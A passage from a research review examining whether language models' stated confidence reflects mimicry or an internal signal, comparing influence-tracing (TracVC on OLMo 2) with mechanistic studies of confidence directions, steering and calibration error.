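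None of these studies removed or rewrote the examples ranked as most influential for stated confidence and then measured that confidence again. Xia and colleagues did not retrain any models, neither Cacioli nor Leng and colleagues selected examples by influence, and the two deletion studies measured other behaviours. An experiment combining these methods could use Luo and colleagues' setup, with the same fine-tuning data and OLMo2-7B.

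A deletion experiment would first need a score for each training example's influence on stated confidence. The score could measure the example's effect on the contrast between a high and a low stated number, averaged over several hundred questions. One would then delete the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model with several random seeds, and ask for its confidence on a separate set of questions. Comparison runs would delete the same number of random examples of similar length from the same datasets.

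The retrained models should state their confidence in a fixed set of answers written by the original model, as well as in their own. Otherwise, a change in the answers could look like a change in confidence, which is the problem Cacioli ran into. The results should include the mean stated confidence, the calibration error and the area under the curve, since a model can lower its stated confidence in every answer without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

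The same setup could test TracVC's main conclusion by deleting content-related and confidence-related examples separately. Based on the ratios for post-training data, deleting confidence-related examples should have the larger effect on OLMo2-13B, while deleting content-related ones should have the larger effect on OLMo2-7B. The confidence-related group may contain only a few dozen examples because the same documents recur across questions. Both groups would have to be expanded to several hundred search results each for deletion to have a measurable effect.

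Rewriting examples would require more care than it did for abstention, because few fine-tuning examples state a confidence that one could change directly. The new replies would have to express more or less doubt while keeping the same facts. Randomly chosen examples would have to be rewritten just as extensively for comparison. If rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect, this would show that the ranking finds examples that are useful for changing a model's confidence, even if deleting them had no effect.

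If neither deleting nor rewriting the selected examples had more effect than doing the same to random ones, the scores might be wrong, or the model might have learned its confidence from too many examples for any small group to matter. To tell these explanations apart, one could add a few hundred examples known to raise stated confidence to the training data and check whether the method ranks them near the top. Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice served the same purpose.

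The experiment would cover only fine-tuning data. Dai and colleagues repeated pre-training without selected sentences, but their models were probably too small to respond sensibly to a confidence prompt. For a model the size of OLMo2-7B, a full pre-training run for each group of deleted documents would take far more compute than repeated fine-tuning.

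## What an influential example does and does not explain

Xia and colleagues found that confidence-related documents influence OLMo2-13B more than content-related ones, and they conclude that the model may be imitating superficial expressions of certainty. They write that language models in general "may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified", which they consider a fundamental limitation of current training regimes. TracVC's scores cannot show this, even if every score correctly measured influence on the confidence statement, because the claim is about whether confidence matches correctness. The content-over-confidence ratio (ccr) does not depend on whether any answer was right.

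### Format, level and fit

Suppose a model answers "Cambridge" and states a confidence of 0.8. One can ask why it gave a number at all (format), why the number was 0.8 and not 0.3 (level), and whether its numbers match how often it is right (calibration). Each of these properties may have its own sources in the training data.

A model would naturally learn the format from generic examples. It can learn to answer a request for a probability with a decimal from a chat that contains such a request, whatever the chat's subject, but not from a biography of Babbage. We should therefore expect confidence-related documents to strongly influence the format even in a perfectly calibrated model.

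Both kinds of document can affect how much confidence a model states. A boastful forum post might raise it for every question, while a page that makes firm claims about Babbage might raise it only for questions about him.

Fit is a property of many exchanges together, and measuring it requires an answer key. Suppose a document changes the stated confidence cᵢ on question i by a small amount δᵢ, and let kᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score then changes by about

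average over all questions of 2 × (cᵢ − kᵢ) × δᵢ

The table uses a model that gives a confidence of 0.8 for every answer and gets 60% of them right. It compares two documents that each change every stated confidence by 0.01.

| Effect on right answers | Effect on wrong answers | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.004 (worse) |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.009 (better) |

On any single question, the two documents have equally strong effects. Only comparing their effects across right and wrong answers shows that one worsens the fit between confidence and correctness while the other improves it.

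Cacioli's experiment with shuffled confidence labels separated fit from the other two in practice. Both training runs ended with a loss of about 0.11, so the model learned the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, but only the real ones made its confidence informative on new questions. A word search like TracVC's could hardly distinguish the two training sets, because they differ only in which confidence number goes with which answer.

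### Two imagined models

Ccr and calibration can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and get the same 60 right.

Model A learned the format from generic confidence examples, such as quiz instructions and weather forecasts. It sets the confidence level using an internal signal of how reliable its answer is, and it learned that signal from so many texts that no single one has much influence. It states 0.9 for 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 0.3 for the other 50, 15 of which are right. The ten content-related documents for each question have little influence compared with the generic examples, so its ccr is low.

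Model B's confidence comes from documents about the subject. For each question, its training data includes pages that firmly assert an answer. Some of these pages are wrong, such as those claiming that people swallow eight spiders a year in their sleep. The model outputs a confidence of 0.95 for every answer, and its ccr is high.

| Model | Invented ccr | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Area under the curve |
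|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 1.6 | always 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A user should rely on A's confidence rather than B's, even though the ratio makes B look more trustworthy. B's confidence might be unjustified even if its documents were accurate. For example, a model can draw on a correct biography of Babbage, misremember it, and answer "Cambridge" with a stated confidence of 0.95, which would be grounded in content but unjustified.

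These models prove only that ccr and calibration do not have to agree. The two could still agree in most real models, and Xia and colleagues could easily check this. They already collected a stated confidence and a correctness judgement for each question, so they could calculate each model's calibration error and area under the curve. However, with 11 models from only four families, a correlation would be weak evidence.

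Without such a link, ccr can at best indicate which of two kinds of retrieved document has more influence on the exchange, not how far to trust a model's confidence.

### The case for a warning sign

Xia and colleagues also make a more modest case that is easier to defend. They call the influence of confidence-related documents on OLMo2-13B a potential source of miscalibration, and their method an initial step. The reasoning is plausible. Most documents found by the confidence search contain nothing about the question, so they can't have taught the model anything about that answer. If they are the main influence for thousands of questions, the model's stated confidence may depend more on the request for a probability than on the answer. A low ccr would then be a reason to test the model's confidence, but it wouldn't settle whether that confidence is well calibrated.

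The direct test is to swap the answer, keep the question and see whether the stated confidence changes. Seo and colleagues (2026) did this with text-only models and, according to *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), found the distribution of stated confidence almost unchanged. This supports the suspicion behind the mimicry claim better than ccr does, because it tests directly whether stated confidence depends on the answer.

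Yang and colleagues extended the test to models that answer questions about images. They replaced a model's description of the image with a different description and measured how often its distribution of confidence scores stayed nearly the same. This happened in about 40% of cases for a model with 4 billion parameters, and in 82 to 90% after training meant to improve its calibration. A larger model with the same training had a calibration error of only 0.081, yet its average confidence rose slightly when they hid its entire reasoning from it.

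Xia and colleagues therefore have good reason to look for grounding as a property separate from calibration. But Yang and colleagues measured grounding by changing what the model reads before it states its confidence, which TracVC does not do.

### A confidence signal formed before the request

Researchers can also test the mimicry claim by studying a model's internal computation. For each token, the model passes a list of several thousand numbers from layer to layer. This list is the token's internal state, and researchers can read it, replace it or add to it.

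*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies when a model forms its confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, with further tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small. The prompt contained a question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break and a request to choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model's internal state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so its state at the line break cannot reflect the request that follows.

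This state nevertheless affected the stated confidence. Adding a "high confidence" direction to it raised the number, and adding a "low confidence" direction lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the reply, the same intervention worked best in layers 30 to 35. Transplanting the state from a low-confidence exchange into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Interventions at the token just after the line break had almost no effect.

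The team also blocked the paths by which one token reads from another, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When the final token could not read from the line break, the stated digit changed in about 21% of cases. When it could not read from the question and answer, the digit changed in about 10%, no more than in a control condition. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model gathers information about its answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. Since most digits stayed the same even when the path from the line break was blocked, they consider this the main route but not the only one.

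These results make the mimicry claim less plausible. If the number were only a learned response to words like "probability", the model's internal state before the request should not affect it. The results suggest that the model is closer to Model A, which has a signal about its own answer and later puts it into the requested format.

Stated confidence reflected information beyond the probabilities of the answer tokens, but this did not make it a better guide to correctness. Six measures based on those probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of "sophisticated self-evaluation". However, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an area under the curve of 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.75 for average token probability.

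*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by the team's first author, suggests that this information might reflect how committed a model is to its answer. Kumaran asked eight models for an answer and a confidence rating. In a later prompt, each model chose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in area under the curve. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state after the answer predicted the later choice with an area of about 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66.

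Stated confidence should predict the model's choice somewhat better than its correctness, because the confidence and the choice both come from the model, while correctness depends on the world. To account for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models without explicit reasoning, what remained still predicted the choice (median 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence about correctness, which is doubtful for reasoning models. If the result holds, high stated confidence means roughly that the model would stand by its answer. The poor match between confidence and correctness would then be consistent with the mimicry claim, but it would come from a state tied to the model's own answer rather than from a stock phrase.

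### Components that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same two-step procedure as TracVC and a confidence scale from 0 to 99. They measured the model's average preference for high numbers, such as 80 and 90, minus its average preference for low ones, such as 10 and 20. This difference resembles the high-minus-low contrast that would suit influence scores, but they applied it to internal components instead of documents.

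They selected wrong answers for which inserting the correct answer sharply lowered this measure. They then estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference. In Qwen, the 3,000 strongest of about 528,000 connections reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 75 to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and largely the same across question sets.

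Zhao and colleagues next computed the average change the wrong answers caused in the ten most important components, and subtracted part of it while the model stated its confidence. The table gives the calibration error before steering and at the best steering strength tested.

| Model | Question set | Before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | 0.551 | 0.103 |
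| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 0.647 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.626 | 0.109 |

The improvements are large, but lowering every stated confidence would produce much of the same result. Qwen2.5-3B answered about 21% of the Natural Questions correctly. If it had always stated 21% confidence, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.165. Steering reduced the Brier score from 0.485 to 0.159, only slightly better than that constant. Zhao and colleagues did not report the area under the curve, which would show whether steering also helped the model separate right from wrong answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these components raise the level of stated confidence, but weak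 evidence about how they affect its match with correctness.

A control experiment fits the mimicry claim better. The researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers, such as "architect" for Henry Feilden's occupation, with the truth ("politician"), a synonym ("political leader"), another plausible but wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). All four replacements lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 on their scale. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true". The components also overlap little with those that retrieve facts, as the two lists of ten share only three entries.

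Other evidence in the paper is less favourable to the claim. For some wrong answers, inserting the correct answer raised the model's preference for high confidence numbers. The same search on these cases found a set of components that included none of the original ten. The components that inflate confidence are therefore only part of what produces it, and other parts may respond to whether an answer is true.

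These results do not directly contradict Kumaran and colleagues' results, since a model's stated confidence can depend on its own answer without tracking whether that answer is right. The models also differ greatly in size and calibration. Gemma 3 27B had a calibration error of 0.12, while the smaller models started with errors of up to 0.65.

### Accuracy and stated confidence on separate tracks

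*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares what a model's internal state reveals about its accuracy with the confidence it states, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Miao and Ungar sampled 50 answers to each question to measure how often the model was right. They then trained a linear model to predict this share from the internal state. In the version of Qwen without post-training, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even when the prompt did not mention confidence. A second linear model predicted stated confidence.

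Each linear model defines a direction in the space of internal states. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer, about as low as for two random directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The internal states contain information about accuracy, but the model does not use it when it states a number.

Two perpendicular directions can carry the same information. For example, if every internal state has equal first and second entries, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical values. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests on groups of ten directions. When they removed all ten for accuracy, 96 to 99% of the ability to predict stated confidence remained, so the overlap seems small. However, the strongest correlation between the two groups was 0.40 in one layer, which suggests that the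 signals are weakly related.

They then used the accuracy signal to correct the stated confidence. For each question, they predicted the model's accuracy and shifted its internal state by the amount expected to make its average stated confidence match that prediction. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The error fell by factors of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the 4 to 7 given in the paper.

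This does not show that the models could have made the correction themselves. Miao and Ungar supplied the link between the two signals by training the predictor on questions with known answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that researchers can also decode confidence from positions where changing the internal state does not affect the reply, so information can be present without being used. Miao and Ungar's setting also differs from TracVC's, because the model rated its chance of solving a problem before answering.

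Even so, the result supports the first half of the mimicry claim, that models learn to state confidence without connecting it to their accuracy. It counts against the second half, that they don't learn when confidence is justified, if that means learning anything about when an answer is likely to be right. Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B supports the same conclusion. A linear classifier on the model's internal state separated right from wrong answers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence.

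If only the link between internal states and stated confidence is missing, training should be able to supply it without teaching the model new facts. Training on Cacioli's 2,000 labelled examples partly did this. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training reduced the gap between Llama-3-8B's mean confidence and its accuracy from 52 percentage points to less than 5. The training mainly sharpened the link in the late layers.

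### Explanations from data and from mechanism

None of these internal studies tested an OLMo model, so they cannot confirm or refute what Xia and colleagues report about OLMo2-13B. The closest overlap is Llama-3.1-8B, which Miao and Ungar studied and which is the starting point for TracVC's Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B.

Mechanism explanations would not replace a data explanation even if they covered the same models. A data explanation describes how a model's stated confidence would differ if its training had been different, while a mechanism explanation describes how it would differ if some part of the finished model's computation were changed. Zhao and colleagues can show that a component in layer 30 of Qwen raises stated confidence, but not whether forum posts, confident chat replies or a reward model caused this. Conversely, a perfect influence score could identify the documents responsible without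 showing whether the model uses a signal about its own answer.

Each type of explanation can still narrow down the other. Miao and Ungar took confidence directions from models without post-training and added them to the instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this moved the average stated confidence from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%. Since the direction existed before post-training, pre-training data must have helped to create it. This doesn't show that pre-training also set the high default level. To find out whether it did, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing models before and after each stage of post-training.

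Researchers could test both kinds of explanation together on the OLMo 2 models. They could repeat the transplant experiment on OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-13B. If the mimicry claim is right about the larger model, replacing the internal state after the answer should change stated confidence less in that model than in the smaller one. They could also look for the documents that strengthened an internal direction for confidence, using that direction as the measured quantity in an influence score, as Kowal and colleagues did for other traits.

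For most models, outside researchers can do only part of this work.

| What the developer publishes | Examples | Study internal computation | Trace training documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and all training data | OLMo 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters and post-training data | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | Yes | Post-training only |
| Parameters only | Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 | Yes | No |
| Neither | GPT, Claude and Gemini models | No | No |

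Xia and colleagues call secret training data a practical constraint, not a weakness of their method. That is fair, but the constraint weakens their claim about "current training regimes", since they could not examine the data behind the most widely used models. Studying internal computation would not solve this, because even if it revealed a component in Gemma that inflates confidence, no one outside Google could check which documents produced it.

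Outside researchers can still measure the calibration of a commercial model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and they can swap its answers to see whether its stated confidence changes. These tests can show that the confidence is poorly calibrated or doesn't depend on the answer. They can't show whether the cause is the pre-training text, the preference data or the reward, which the developer would need to know to correct the problem at its source.
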